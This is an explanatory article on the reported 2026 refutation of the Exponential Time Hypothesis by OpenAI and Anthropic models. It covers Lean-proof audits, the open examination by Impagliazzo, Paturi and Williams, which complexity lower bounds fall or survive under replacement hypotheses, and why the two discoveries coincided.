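OpenAI's Lean theorem is about a machine that takes any k-SAT formula, for fixed k, and outputs the exact number of satisfying assignments. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, the formula has to be in a fixed format, and the number of steps is at most a polynomial in the length of the input times

2^O(n(log log n)²/√(log n)).

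The theorem also limits the machine to a polynomial amount of tape.

Small changes could make a statement like this trivially true. For example, if n were the length of the formula in bits instead of the number of variables, exhaustive search would already be subexponential in n. Naming one of N variables takes about log₂ N bits, so a formula containing N variables is at least about N log₂ N bits long, while exhaustive search takes about 2^N steps.

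The order of the quantifiers also matters. It is easy to prove that for every n there is a machine that quickly solves all formulas on n variables, since the machine could contain a table of all the answers. Refuting uniform ETH requires one machine that works for every n. The definition must also restrict the machine to finitely many states. Otherwise it could store the entire formula in its state and give the answer as soon as it finished reading.

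An audit in *ProofVMM* (2026), which proposes a rating system for checks of Lean proofs, covers several of these points for theorems about multiplying whole numbers on a Turing machine. The auditors confirmed that the machine has a finite alphabet and finitely many states, and that it must multiply correctly at every input length, including those too short for the time bound to apply.

Readers can also test a definition on known cases. In *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* (2026), the formal model reproduces the published step counts of all test runs but one. For that run, the published count is 1,073 and the recomputed count is 1,173. The recomputed count is evidently right, because another machine that should take equally long also takes 1,173 steps. For the ETH statements, a reader could check that the formal definition of counting gives 24 satisfying assignments for the formula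 (x or y or w) and (not x or z or u).

*On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* has a further safeguard that a disproof of ETH lacks. It uses the same definition to prove that certain machines exist and that others do not, so a definition that was always true or always false would contradict one of the results. The ETH theorems only state that a fast algorithm exists. If their definition of running time were too generous, they would be easier to prove, and Lean would not detect the mistake.

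At least two people have read OpenAI's formal statement. Szeider checked it on 27 October, the day after the announcement, and found it "a correct statement of the intended result", though for a weaker bound than the paper's. He didn't judge the printed proof. According to Novaknown, a volunteer named Totó Busnello read both companies' formal statements but didn't compare them with the papers. Novaknown names Busnello as the only human reader of either statement, overlooking Szeider.

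Szeider's check matters because he considered what the theorem was supposed to say. If he is right about the statement, OpenAI's Lean proof disproves ETH even if the printed proof contains a mistake. As far as these accounts show, nobody has published a comparable check of Anthropic's statement, although Busnello's reading means it no longer depends only on AI models.

### OpenAI's weaker bound

The bound in OpenAI's Lean theorem has an extra factor of log log n in the exponent compared with the bound in its paper. The paper's interpolation algorithm with parity checks gives a bound of the same form, so OpenAI presumably formalized that algorithm and left out the separate one in Appendix D, which gives the sharper bound.

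Disproving ETH only requires the exponent to become a vanishing fraction of n, and it does. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the fraction (log log n)²/√(log n) equals 1 at n = 2^65,536 and 1/64 at n = 2^(2^32), and it keeps falling towards zero. The corresponding fraction in the sharper bound is already 1/16 at n = 2^65,536.

Alkan reports an estimate that the checked bound beats exhaustive search only above roughly 10^2,389 variables. Using natural logarithms and setting the hidden constant to 1 gives the same number, so the real threshold is probably much higher.

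Anthropic's Lean proof covers the main theorem of its paper, according to Novaknown. The sharper bound therefore also has a formal proof, but for Claude's algorithm rather than OpenAI's.

### Comparing Lean with the paper

A paper can easily claim more than its Lean proof establishes. On Artificial Wasteland, the kernels found no errors in the 26 proofs, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files prove. OpenAI's Lean proof also establishes a weaker bound than its paper claims, though OpenAI discloses this in the document describing what the proof covers.

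AI models made this comparison for Anthropic's proof, and they also wrote and reviewed the Lean proof. Anthropic acknowledges in its paper that the comparison was "not a mechanical check", so a blind spot that the models share could let an error through.

If the models had misstated the theorem in Lean, the formal proof might not disprove ETH. If they had only overlooked a difference between the printed proof and the Lean proof, the printed proof might be wrong, but the Lean proof would still establish the theorem.

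*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) finds that OpenAI's Lean proof of its earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to its written proof. A model that translates a written argument into Lean can change the argument's meaning until Lean accepts the result, so successful compilation doesn't show that the written argument was correct.

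They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem, even the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops). This is a serious objection if a company presents a Lean proof as a check of its entire paper, but it is much less of a problem for ETH itself. A general method would have to handle every possible text, whereas here a reader only has to understand one theorem and the definitions it uses, most of which are standard.

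Majdoddin and Szeider separately calculated crossover points from the recursion in Anthropic's printed argument, and their results agree. This makes an error in the recursion's arithmetic unlikely, though it doesn't verify the whole proof, and Majdoddin had help from Claude models.

### Turing machines and ordinary computers

Novaknown reports that both companies' Lean proofs measure running time on a theoretical machine, while the papers give running times for the ordinary-computer model. An algorithm's running time depends on the machine. A Turing machine stores data on tapes and moves along them one cell at a time, so it needs many steps to reach a distant cell. A random-access machine (RAM), like an ordinary computer, can read any memory cell in one step.

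For ETH, the choice between these two standard models makes no difference. A RAM can simulate T steps of a multitape Turing machine in time proportional to T. A Turing machine can simulate T steps of a RAM in about T² steps, ignoring smaller factors, by searching its stored data each time the RAM would read a cell. If T is 2^f(n), then T² is 2^(2f(n)), and 2f(n)/n tends to zero whenever f(n)/n does. OpenAI's algorithm slows down even less on a Turing machine because it uses only polynomial memory, so each search is short.

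But neither company had formalized the step between machine models. Carlos Toledo, who independently replicates Lean proofs using tools written with Claude, pointed this out on 26 October. On 6 November he reported Lean checks that closed the gap for both proofs, along with a formal running-time bound for the ordinary-computer model. Alkan dates the work to 2–5 November and describes the gap slightly differently, as the step from each company's own machine model to a standard one. That gap could be more serious because a nonstandard machine might be able to do too much in one step.

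Novaknown lists the limitations that Toledo gives in his records. He worked with modified copies of the companies' files. This matters little for the logic, because Lean checks the modified proofs from scratch, but a reader has to inspect the statements in both the copies and the originals. Claude agents wrote the connecting proofs, and a reviewer agent approved the additions to the library. Toledo says this approval "is not human approval". Some connecting steps, presumably routine, exist only in prose, so the chain from the companies' theorems to the ordinary-computer model isn't fully formal.

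Toledo also points out that a person still has to compare the Lean statement of ETH with the textbook one, a step he calls "a reading, not a theorem". More formalization can't remove this step, because the textbook definition is in English.

### The open examination

OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams of MIT to examine its proof, and Williams brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis 27 years earlier. In their *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, they told theoretical computer scientists that OpenAI had informed them of "a claimed refutation" and planned to release the supporting documents. They warned that their names might appear in connection with the release and invited colleagues to take part.

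The three are organizing an examination that others can join. On 26 October they posted their terms on its site, ethdiscussion.blog, and wrote that their involvement "should not be taken as certification of the claim". Their names on the announcement were not an endorsement of the proof. Two days later, Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that OpenAI would partner with them "to verify and study the proof", which could suggest a stronger commitment than they had made.

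Anthropic appointed no outside reviewers of its own, but ethdiscussion.blog has a page, dated 30 October, for replications of the Lean proofs. It includes Toledo and Busnello's work on both companies' results.

As of 7 November, the examiners had not posted a verdict. Alkan names two open tasks: deciding whether the Lean statement of ETH matches the textbook one, and checking OpenAI's sharper bound. An error in the sharper bound would not affect the refutation, because the weaker bound is enough to refute ETH. By 28 November, according to Novaknown, the examiners had not issued a report or set a date for one. They had proposed a virtual meeting before the end of 2026 and were asking other researchers what form it should take.

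Not all researchers and reporters waited for the examiners. On 28 October Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that he hadn't verified the proof but that it was "safe to assume now" that ETH was "toast". Two days later, AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported only that AI "may now have shown it to be wrong". In November Brunner and colleagues stated without qualification that ETH is false and began working out how to replace it.

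On 28 November Novaknown wrote that no person had confirmed either company's proof. The article compares the situation with László Babai's algorithm for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Babai's proof stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it, which Babai then repaired. Experts can overlook a mistake for a long time, which is a good reason to keep reading the printed ETH proofs. But Babai's proof had no Lean version when he announced it, so only readers could catch the error, whereas Lean would have rejected the faulty step.

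Novaknown also quotes Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematical physicist at New York University, who told Scientific American that there was "no one who understands these papers" and could judge whether they were correct. OpenAI announced a result in quantum field theory on the same day as its ETH paper, so he may also have had that result in mind.

### Shorter proofs

The follow-up proofs that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted by 28 October give up the best running time for simplicity, as Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity. Much of the difficulty in the companies' papers comes from choosing parameters that change with n. A refutation of the original ETH can avoid this by fixing a target such as 2^(0.01n) and finding an algorithm that meets it, as Kintali does with a separate algorithm for each constant. Sparsification then leaves a fixed maximum number of clauses per variable.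 Both companies' models needed parity checks to get good bounds when that maximum grows with n, but a proof with a fixed target doesn't need them.

The steps of the interpolation method also become easier to balance. The exponent for computing derivatives is about n(d/p) log(p/d), where d is the degree of the replacements and p is the number of values at which the algorithm evaluates the polynomial. If p is 1,000 times d, then (d/p) log₂(p/d) is about 0.01, whatever n is, and a large enough ratio p/d makes it smaller than any given positive number. In OpenAI's construction, by contrast, d and p both have to grow with n at suitable rates.

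On 21 November, Siggy outlined the refutation for a general audience in a blog post, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026). Siggy, who has a doctorate in physics, had introduced ETH in an earlier post through its consequences for puzzles.

In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof, compared with 67 pages for OpenAI's paper. It is report 347 of 2026 on the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an online research archive. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* lists its full title as *Counting from geographic information retrieval: An elementary refutation of ETH*. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Mazor and Pass call the proof "elementary and self-contained". In mathematics, an "elementary" proof avoids advanced machinery, though it may still be hard to follow. "Self-contained" means that readers don't have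 to look up the main arguments in the companies' papers.

This makes the proof a useful check on the result. A gap in OpenAI's or Anthropic's printed argument wouldn't necessarily affect it, and a specialist can read its 18 pages without learning Lean or trusting that someone else translated the argument into Lean correctly.

In a statement at the end of their paper, which Cook reproduces, Mazor and Pass write that they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem, explore possible constructions and turn proof sketches into formal arguments. They say the main ideas behind the constructions were their own. Unlike the Claude instances that reviewed Anthropic's Lean proof, they can be asked to explain the argument and answer for any mistakes.

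## What falls with the hypothesis and what stands

Novaknown reports that Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis. A typical theorem in these papers has the form "if ETH is true, then problem X takes at least this much time". The theorem remains valid now that ETH is false, but it is no longer evidence of how hard X is.

### A lower bound for cliques

A clique is a set of vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another. In a graph with N vertices, finding a clique of size k by checking every set of k vertices takes about N^k steps. ETH implied that no algorithm does much better. According to Computational Complexity, ETH ruled out finding such a clique in time f(k) × N^o(k) for any computable function f.

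The proof uses a reduction that turns 3-SAT formulas into graphs. The reduction divides a formula's m clauses into k groups. For each group, it creates one vertex for every assignment to the group's variables that satisfies all the group's clauses. It joins two vertices from different groups if their assignments agree on all shared variables. A clique of size k then contains one vertex from each group, and the assignments combine into one that satisfies the whole formula.

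The formula (x or y or w) and (not x or z or u) again serves as an example, with each clause as its own group. Each clause has seven satisfying assignments, so the graph has 14 vertices. In the first group, x is true in four assignments and false in three. In the second, x is true in three and false in four. Connecting the pairs that agree on x gives 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24 edges, one for each satisfying assignment of the formula.

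A group has m/k clauses and at most 3m/k variables, so it contributes at most 2^(3m/k) vertices. Suppose an algorithm finds cliques in time f(k) × N^o(k). For any δ > 0, the exponent of N is then at most δk once k is large enough. If we fix such a k, the running time is at most a constant times 2^(3δm). Building the graph takes about 2^(6m/k) steps, which is also small for large k. Since sparsification makes m proportional to n, 3-SAT would have an algorithm with running time 2^(cn) for every c > 0, and ETH would be false.

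All of this is still correct, but ETH is false, so a fast clique algorithm would no longer lead to a contradiction. The lower bound is no longer supported, though it may well be true.

Refuting the bound with the new algorithms would require a reduction in the other direction, from cliques to formulas. The obvious reduction writes each of the k chosen vertices as a binary number, which takes about k log₂ N variables, and adds a clause for every forbidden choice of two vertices. A subexponential algorithm for these formulas would find cliques in time N^o(k). However, each clause contains about 2 log₂ N variables, too many for either company's algorithm. Splitting each clause into shorter ones would add new variables every time, and there can be more than N² clauses to split.

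### Problems that gain a faster algorithm

ETH also implied that finding the largest clique in a graph with n vertices takes time 2^(cn) for some c > 0. This bound is false, because the problem reduces to 3-SAT with only O(n) variables.

This is easiest to see for vertex cover, the problem of choosing at most k vertices so that every edge has at least one chosen endpoint. The formula has one variable per vertex and a clause (u or v) for every edge uv. It must also test that at most k variables are true. For this test, Chen, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set*, add the variables in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. Round j has n/2^j additions of numbers with about j bits. The total number of bits is about n × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + ...) = 2n, so the test needs only O(n) extra variables.

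The new algorithms therefore solve vertex cover in subexponential time. The vertices outside a vertex cover form an independent set, in which no two vertices are joined, so the algorithms can also find a largest independent set in subexponential time. They can find a largest clique just as fast, because a clique is an independent set in the graph that has edges exactly where the original has none.

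In *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times*, Gaspers (2026) gives a general rule that a problem gains a subexponential algorithm if it reduces to 3-SAT with only a constant-factor increase in size, after a subexponential amount of splitting if necessary. The rule covers all of SNP, the class whose apparent hardness had been an argument for ETH.

For some problems, keeping the number of variables down takes ingenuity. In Exact-One Hitting Set, one of the 21 problems that Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972, the task is to choose elements so that each given set contains exactly one of them. Short clauses can forbid choosing two elements from the same set. Requiring at least one takes a clause as long as the set, and splitting these long clauses into short ones could add about r² variables for r elements.

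Chen and colleagues instead build two formulas, each with at most 2r variables, and subtract their solution counts. Both formulas include a chain of new bits with one link for each long clause. The two bits at a link must be equal if its clause is true and can have any values otherwise. The chain starts with 0 in both formulas but ends with 0 in the first and 1 in the second. If all long clauses are true, all the bits must be equal, so there is exactly one way to set the chain in the first formula and none in the second. If some clause is false, flipping every bit after its link turns each solution of one formula into a solution of the other, so these solutions cancel.

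For the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the formulas have six and four satisfying assignments, and the difference of two corresponds to the choices {2} and {1, 3}. The method works only because the new algorithms count satisfying assignments.

### Problems that gain nothing

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour through n cities. Encoding each city's position on the tour takes about log₂ n bits, so a formula for the problem needs about n log₂ n variables, not counting any used to add up distances. With that many variables, the exponent in the new algorithms' running time is on the order of n√(log n) log log n, which grows faster than n. Fortnow notes that the best algorithm for the problem still takes roughly 2^n steps.

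He says the same of subset sum, the problem of choosing some of n given numbers that add up to a target. Its best algorithm takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. Vertex cover needed few extra variables because its formula adds up ones, so most of the sums are short. But if the numbers in subset sum have n digits each, adding them up the same way takes about n² bits.

The speedup can disappear when a solution must also be connected. Gaspers explains that natural formulas for such problems need about n log n variables, as they do for the travelling salesman problem. Vertex cover now has a subexponential algorithm, but when the chosen vertices must also form a connected subgraph, his new algorithm takes time 1.6444^n.

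Bernardo Subercaseaux's result for Turing machines, posted on the day of OpenAI's announcement, has the same limitation. A nondeterministic Turing machine may guess as it runs, and the obvious way to simulate it is to try every possible guess, which takes time exponential in its number of steps T. Subercaseaux's result reduces this to 2^O(T(log log T)³/√(log T)). But a machine needs at least about n log n steps to write down a guessed tour of n cities, so the result doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem either.

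### Max-3-SAT

The Max-3-SAT problem is to find the assignment that satisfies the most clauses of a formula, even if no assignment satisfies them all. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams proposed the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis, which says roughly that no algorithm solves this problem in c^n time for any constant c below 2, even when the number of clauses is proportional to n.

Majdoddin shows that this hypothesis is false too. Claude's recursion works for tables of any integers, so it can count the assignments that satisfy exactly j clauses, for every j, in time 2^O(m/√(log m)). One way is to multiply an assignment's contribution by a large number B for each clause it satisfies and by 1 for each clause it violates. In the formula above, 24 assignments satisfy both clauses and 8 satisfy exactly one, so the sum is 24B² + 8B. If B is larger than 2^n, the counts are the digits of the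 sum in base B.

Majdoddin adds that the refutation already follows from either company's theorem, by a reduction due to Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane, although neither paper mentions it. The general bound for 3-SAT doesn't carry over to Max-3-SAT on formulas with many clauses per variable, because sparsification preserves the satisfying assignments but not the number of clauses that other assignments violate.

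### Bounds that relied on SETH

SETH supported lower bounds for problems that have polynomial-time algorithms. In the orthogonal vectors problem, for example, the input is two lists of N vectors of zeros and ones, and the task is to find a vector from each list such that no position has a 1 in both. Checking every pair takes about N² comparisons. Under SETH, no algorithm solves this problem in time N^(2-ε) for any fixed ε > 0 if the number of coordinates grows faster than log N.

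The reduction from k-SAT to this problem splits the variables into two halves. Each of the 2^(n/2) assignments to a half becomes a vector with a 1 for every clause that the assignment does not satisfy by itself. Two vectors, one from each half, have no 1 in common exactly when their assignments together satisfy every clause. Since N is 2^(n/2), an algorithm with running time N^(2-ε) would solve k-SAT in time 2^((1-ε/2)n), for every k.

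This bound is no longer supported, but part of it can be saved. Brunner and colleagues point to an older hypothesis, by Marek Cygan and others, that no algorithm achieves a fixed saving over 2^n for satisfiability with clauses of unlimited length. The new algorithms do not refute this hypothesis, and the reduction above works for clauses of any length, so under it the bound still holds for vectors with many coordinates, one per clause. For short vectors, the argument also needs sparsification, and no suitable version is known for clauses of unlimited length.

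Unconditional lower bounds would avoid the problem, but *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* describes proving them for general models of computation as far beyond current techniques.

### A return to a hypothesis from 1990

Brunner and colleagues, who call themselves the MIT Hardness Group, propose replacing ETH with an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). In 1990, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured that for every fixed ε between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves satisfiability in time 2^(L^(1-ε)), where L is the length of the formula and clauses may have any length. SH rules out an exponent of L^0.99, for example, but allows L/log L, so it is compatible with the new algorithms.

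After the refutation, several researchers proposed a similar replacement, Weak ETH, under which 3-SAT on n variables cannot be solved in time 2^(n^(1-ε)). Brunner and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses are equivalent. They first replace each long clause with a small circuit, using one new variable per gate. This gives a 3-SAT formula with O(L) variables and clauses.

They then use sparsification to replace the number of clauses with the number of variables. The usual argument keeps ε constant and produces 2^(εn) sparser formulas, which would take longer than 2^(n^0.99). They therefore let ε shrink like n^(-δ), which gives about 2^(n^(1-δ)) formulas with at most about n^(1+Cδ) clauses each, for some constant C. If C were 10 and δ were 0.01, there would be about 2^(n^0.99) formulas with at most about n^1.1 clauses each. An algorithm that took time 2^(s^0.9) on a formula with s variables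 and clauses would then need about 2^(n^0.99) steps for each one, and the total would still be low enough to violate Weak ETH.

Old reductions still give lower bounds when SH replaces ETH. If a reduction turns a formula with s variables and clauses into an instance of size N, where N is about s^b, then SH rules out time 2^(N^(1/b-ε)) for the target problem. For example, drawing a formula in the plane may require replacing up to about s² crossings with small gadgets, so b is 2. An algorithm that runs in time 2^(N^0.49) would then solve 3-SAT in time 2^(s^0.98), which SH rules out. The table lists some running times that each hypothesis excludes, for every fixed ε > 0.

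| Problem | Excluded by ETH | Excluded by SH |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover, independent set, 3-coloring | 2^o(n) | 2^(n^(1-ε)) |
| Hamiltonian cycle in planar graphs | 2^o(√n) | 2^(n^(1/2-ε)) |
| Travelling salesman with points in the plane | 2^o(√n) | 2^(n^(1/2-ε)) |
| Travelling salesman with points in space | 2^o(n^(2/3)) | 2^(n^(2/3-ε)) |
| k × k Clique | 2^o(k log k) | 2^(k^(1-ε)) |

The ETH bound for vertex cover and independent set is now false. The SH bound for both problems is close to the best possible, because the exponent of the new algorithms exceeds n^(1-ε) for every fixed ε once n is large. Brunner and colleagues contrast results like these with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

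### What SH cannot recover

The last row of the table shows the loss of precision. In k × k Clique, the vertices form a k × k grid, and the task is to find a clique with one vertex from each row. Trying every choice takes about k^k = 2^(k log₂ k) steps, and ETH implied that this is nearly optimal. SH does not rule out an algorithm that takes 2^O(k) steps, because such an algorithm would solve 3-SAT with an exponent of about s/log s, which SH allows.

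Stefan Szeider therefore proposes adopting the old bound for k × k Clique as a separate hypothesis. Molter (2026) explains in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* that this hypothesis also implies the bound f(k) × N^o(k) for ordinary cliques, so the first example in this section would have support again. Szeider also tried applying OpenAI's tensor-network method directly to k × k Clique, but the method beats the old bound only if nearly all pairs of rows have every possible edge between them.

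Some lower bounds for approximation algorithms relied on Gap-ETH, a stronger hypothesis than ETH. It stated that exponential time is needed even to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates a fixed fraction of the clauses. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) studies how quickly one can approximate the shortest network connecting given points. Its lower bounds are nearly tight under Weak ETH and would have matched the known algorithms under Gap-ETH. According to the paper, the reduction is still informative without Gap-ETH, because a faster approximation scheme would give a faster algorithm for the gap version of 3-SAT, and the known algorithms for that problem need sophisticated algebra.

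SH is supported mainly by the lack of a better algorithm, as were two conjectures that recently fell. One was that no algorithm finds three of n numbers adding up to zero in time n^(2-ε), and the other was that none finds all shortest paths in a graph in time n^(3-ε). Anthropic obtained algorithms with exponents 1.9992 and 2.9995, respectively. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch lists both conjectures with ETH as hardness assumptions that had recently fallen. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* notes that computer scientists disagree about whether Weak ETH is reasonable.

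There is some evidence specific to the new methods. Majdoddin proves that no algorithm in a class similar to Claude's recursion, with two evenly balanced ways of merging the nodes, runs in time 2^(n^(1-c)) for any fixed c > 0. So refuting SH would take a different kind of algorithm. The record of older algorithms suggested the same about ETH.

A weaker hypothesis would be less likely to be false but would support fewer bounds. Gasarch suggests assuming only that, for some c between 0 and 1, 3-SAT has no algorithm with running time 2^(n^c). Brunner and colleagues name a similar assumption as the fallback if SH fails. They also discuss a stronger proposal by Li, which rules out time 2^(L/(log L)^c) for a chosen constant c. The new algorithms refute this proposal for c < 1/2, but it remains open for c ≥ 1/2.

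### Lower bounds from FPT ≠ W[1]

Molter starts from the conjecture that FPT ≠ W[1], which concerns cliques rather than satisfiability. A problem with a parameter k is fixed-parameter tractable, or in FPT, if an algorithm solves it in time F(k) × n^c, for some computable function F and a constant c independent of k. W[1] is the class of problems that reduce to finding a clique of size k, by reductions in which the new parameter is bounded by a function of the old one. The conjecture is therefore that finding a clique of size k is not fixed-parameter tractable. Its role in this field is like that of P ≠ NP.

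ETH implied FPT ≠ W[1], so that conjecture has lost one argument in its favor, but the new algorithms do not refute it. FPT ≠ W[1] is weaker than the old bound for cliques. An algorithm with running time N^√k would break that bound without refuting FPT ≠ W[1], because the exponent of N still grows with k.

The binary formula for cliques, which did not help refute the old bound, can give a new one. For a graph with n vertices, it has about p = k log₂ n variables. Suppose an algorithm solved satisfiability, with clauses of any length, in time 2^(p/k) once p is above some cutoff that depends on k. Above the cutoff, this is about 2^(log₂ n) = n steps. Below it, the exponential part of the running time depends only on k. In both cases, finding a clique of size k would take time F(k) × n^c, which would contradict the conjecture that FPT ≠ W[1]. So if the conjecture is true, satisfiability with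 clauses of any length has no subexponential algorithm of this kind, even though 3-SAT has one.

The function F has to be computable, so the argument excludes only algorithms whose cutoffs are computable. With this restriction, Molter recovers many of the old bounds, including some with logarithmic factors that would be lost under SH. For example, ETH implied that no algorithm could find the smallest number of colors needed to color a graph in time 2^o(t log t), where t is the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree. FPT ≠ W[1] gives the same exponent. Molter also proves seven new bounds, six of which match the old exponents.

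FPT ≠ W[1] is not known to imply SH. The binary formula has few variables, but its number of clauses can grow as a power of n, so an algorithm that violated SH could still take more than polynomial time on it, even for a fixed clique size.

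## What two simultaneous discoveries show about the labs' models

ETH was open for 27 years before two companies' models refuted it at about the same time. This could be a coincidence, a leak or a sign that the two models are equally strong.

### When each model found its proof

Anthropic says Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October 2026. Novaknown gives the same date for OpenAI's discovery without giving a source, but other details fit it. The first draft of OpenAI's preprint apparently dates from 17 October, so its model probably had a proof by then. Novaknown also cites a report in the journal *Science* that this first version was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. This is consistent with the 16 October date, since the announcement came ten days later.

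The two discoveries may not have happened on the same day. A model can work on a proof for days, and the companies may have dated different stages of the work. Anthropic's date is for the core algorithm, while OpenAI's could be for a complete argument. The evidence more strongly supports the claim that the discoveries happened within a few days of each other.

### Did one lab know of the other's result?

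Anthropic knew of OpenAI's result when it published, but this can explain only the release, not a discovery ten days earlier.

Claude probably had not seen OpenAI's argument, because its own proof has a different central step. A hint is harder to rule out. Someone who had heard that the hypothesis was false could have told Claude to look only for an algorithm, and the finished proof would not show it. Some people outside OpenAI knew before the announcement, because the company had told Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams.

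The best evidence against a hint is the date. If both models had their proofs by 17 October, a rumor had hardly any time to spread. However, the date for Claude comes only from Anthropic. A company can prove such a date without revealing the result by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which anyone can later check against the file, but Anthropic doesn't mention one in its statement. Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, also reports that the models reached the result independently, but links only to the companies' own releases. Independent discovery is still the most likely explanation, because there is no sign of a leak and the two proofs differ where copying would show.

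### Was the mathematics newly within reach?

People also make simultaneous discoveries, often because a recent result has brought a problem within reach. Anthropic's bibliography lists some recent work of this kind, including Björklund and Kaski's 2024 theorem on the asymptotic rank conjecture and a 2026 conference paper by Cornelius Brand, Radu Curticapean, Kaski and others on tensors with many indices.

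None of these papers seems to have made both proofs possible. The interpolation argument in OpenAI's main text doesn't use tensor networks, and Claude's identity comes from much older mathematics (octonions in the simple version, partitions in the sharper one). The follow-up proofs also suggest that these papers weren't needed. For example, Mazor and Pass's proof takes only 18 pages, and they call the argument elementary and self-contained.

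So people could probably have refuted ETH years earlier. Something similar happened in complexity theory in 1987, when Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently proved that nondeterministic machines with limited memory can recognize "no" answers as well as "yes" answers. Many researchers had expected the opposite, and the proof was short. With ETH, too, the common belief that no subexponential algorithm existed discouraged people from looking for one. The necessary mathematics already existed, which helps explain why both models could succeed, but not why they did so in the same month.

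### Did OpenAI's October release draw attention to ETH?

The release of 712 papers on 6 October better explains why both discoveries came in the same month. Some of the papers improved algorithms that researchers had struggled to improve for decades. One gave a faster way to multiply matrices, and another gave a Fourier transform slightly faster than the standard method from the 1960s. Anyone at Anthropic who read the list had a new reason to try famous problems about running times, and ETH was among the most famous still open. Researchers at OpenAI, who had just published results in this area, would naturally turn to the remaining problems.

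Ten days was long enough to do the work, since even a single copy of Claude could have written its 14 million tokens in less than two days. If the work takes so little time, the date of discovery depends mostly on when someone gives the problem to a capable model.

All this evidence is circumstantial, because Anthropic hasn't said who chose the problem or when. The labs may also have been working through similar lists, since the number of famous open problems is limited. In that case, they would have overlapped on ETH even if the October release hadn't prompted it.

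### Are the models equally strong?

Both models were strong enough to refute ETH, but that doesn't mean they were equally strong. If two students answer the same exam question correctly, we can't tell from that which is the better student, especially if the question turns out to be easier than it looked.

Other results suggest that the labs are close in ability but not equal on every problem. OpenAI had published far more proofs than Anthropic by October. Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, after OpenAI had proved only a weaker "quasi" version. A research version of Claude had failed to prove it in August, so Anthropic's systems must have improved considerably within three months, unless people contributed much more to the November proof.

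The most plausible explanation is that both labs had similarly strong models that could solve the problem, and both had reason to try it in October. The exact timing can then be chance. If each lab succeeded on a random day in the same three weeks, they would match to the day about one time in 21, and to within two days more than one time in five. With ten such problems, the chance of at least one same-day match would be about 39%.

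### What the identical time bound suggests

Both papers give the running time 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)). The original discoveries may not have had the same bound, so the match may not be strong evidence that the models found the same thing.

OpenAI's Lean proof covers only a weaker bound. Novaknown quotes the accompanying document as saying that "the October 25 manuscript gives the sharper time bound". The first draft may therefore have had only the weaker bound, in which case OpenAI's bound came to match Anthropic's during the ten days of revision. Anthropic doesn't give the bound that Claude reached on 16 October either.

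The results match largely because both methods face the same obstacle, formulas with many clauses, which produce the factor log log n. Two models that improve their algorithms until they meet this obstacle can easily stop at the same expression. The match is therefore some evidence about the available tools, but little evidence about the true difficulty of 3-SAT, which may have a much faster algorithm.

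The simultaneous discoveries are only weak evidence that the models are equally strong. The published bounds reflect days of further work at each lab, and people at both companies helped prepare the papers. Comparing the models would require their first outputs.

### A second case: VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November, US time, both companies published proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. Leslie Valiant proposed this algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP in 1979.

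The conjecture is about two functions that have almost the same formula. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad - bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices too, the formula for the permanent is the formula for the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. Determinants are easy to compute, but no fast method is known for permanents.

An algebraic circuit computes a polynomial by adding and multiplying variables and constants, and can reuse intermediate results. VP contains the families of polynomials whose degree, number of variables and circuit size all grow at most polynomially. VNP contains exponentially long sums of such polynomials, including the permanent. Proving VP ≠ VNP means proving that the permanent has no circuits of polynomial size.

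According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic proved that circuits for the permanent of an n × n matrix need size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)). OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, according to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026). Both theorems hold in number systems where 1 + 1 is not 0.

Both bounds grow faster than every polynomial, but not by much. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, Anthropic's bound at n = 2^4096 is n^16 and OpenAI's is n^8. The best known method takes about 2^n steps. The ETH refutations also only just cross the conjecture's threshold.

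新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) puts the two releases 3 hours and 47 minutes apart, with Anthropic first this time. Anthropic's 70-page paper comes with 73,000 lines of Lean, while OpenAI's proof has 440,000 lines. If OpenAI's systems had started writing those lines only after seeing Anthropic's paper, they would have had to produce about 116,000 an hour. Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem averaged about 49,000 lines an hour, or 13 million in 11 days. OpenAI therefore very likely had its proof, or most of it, before Anthropic published.

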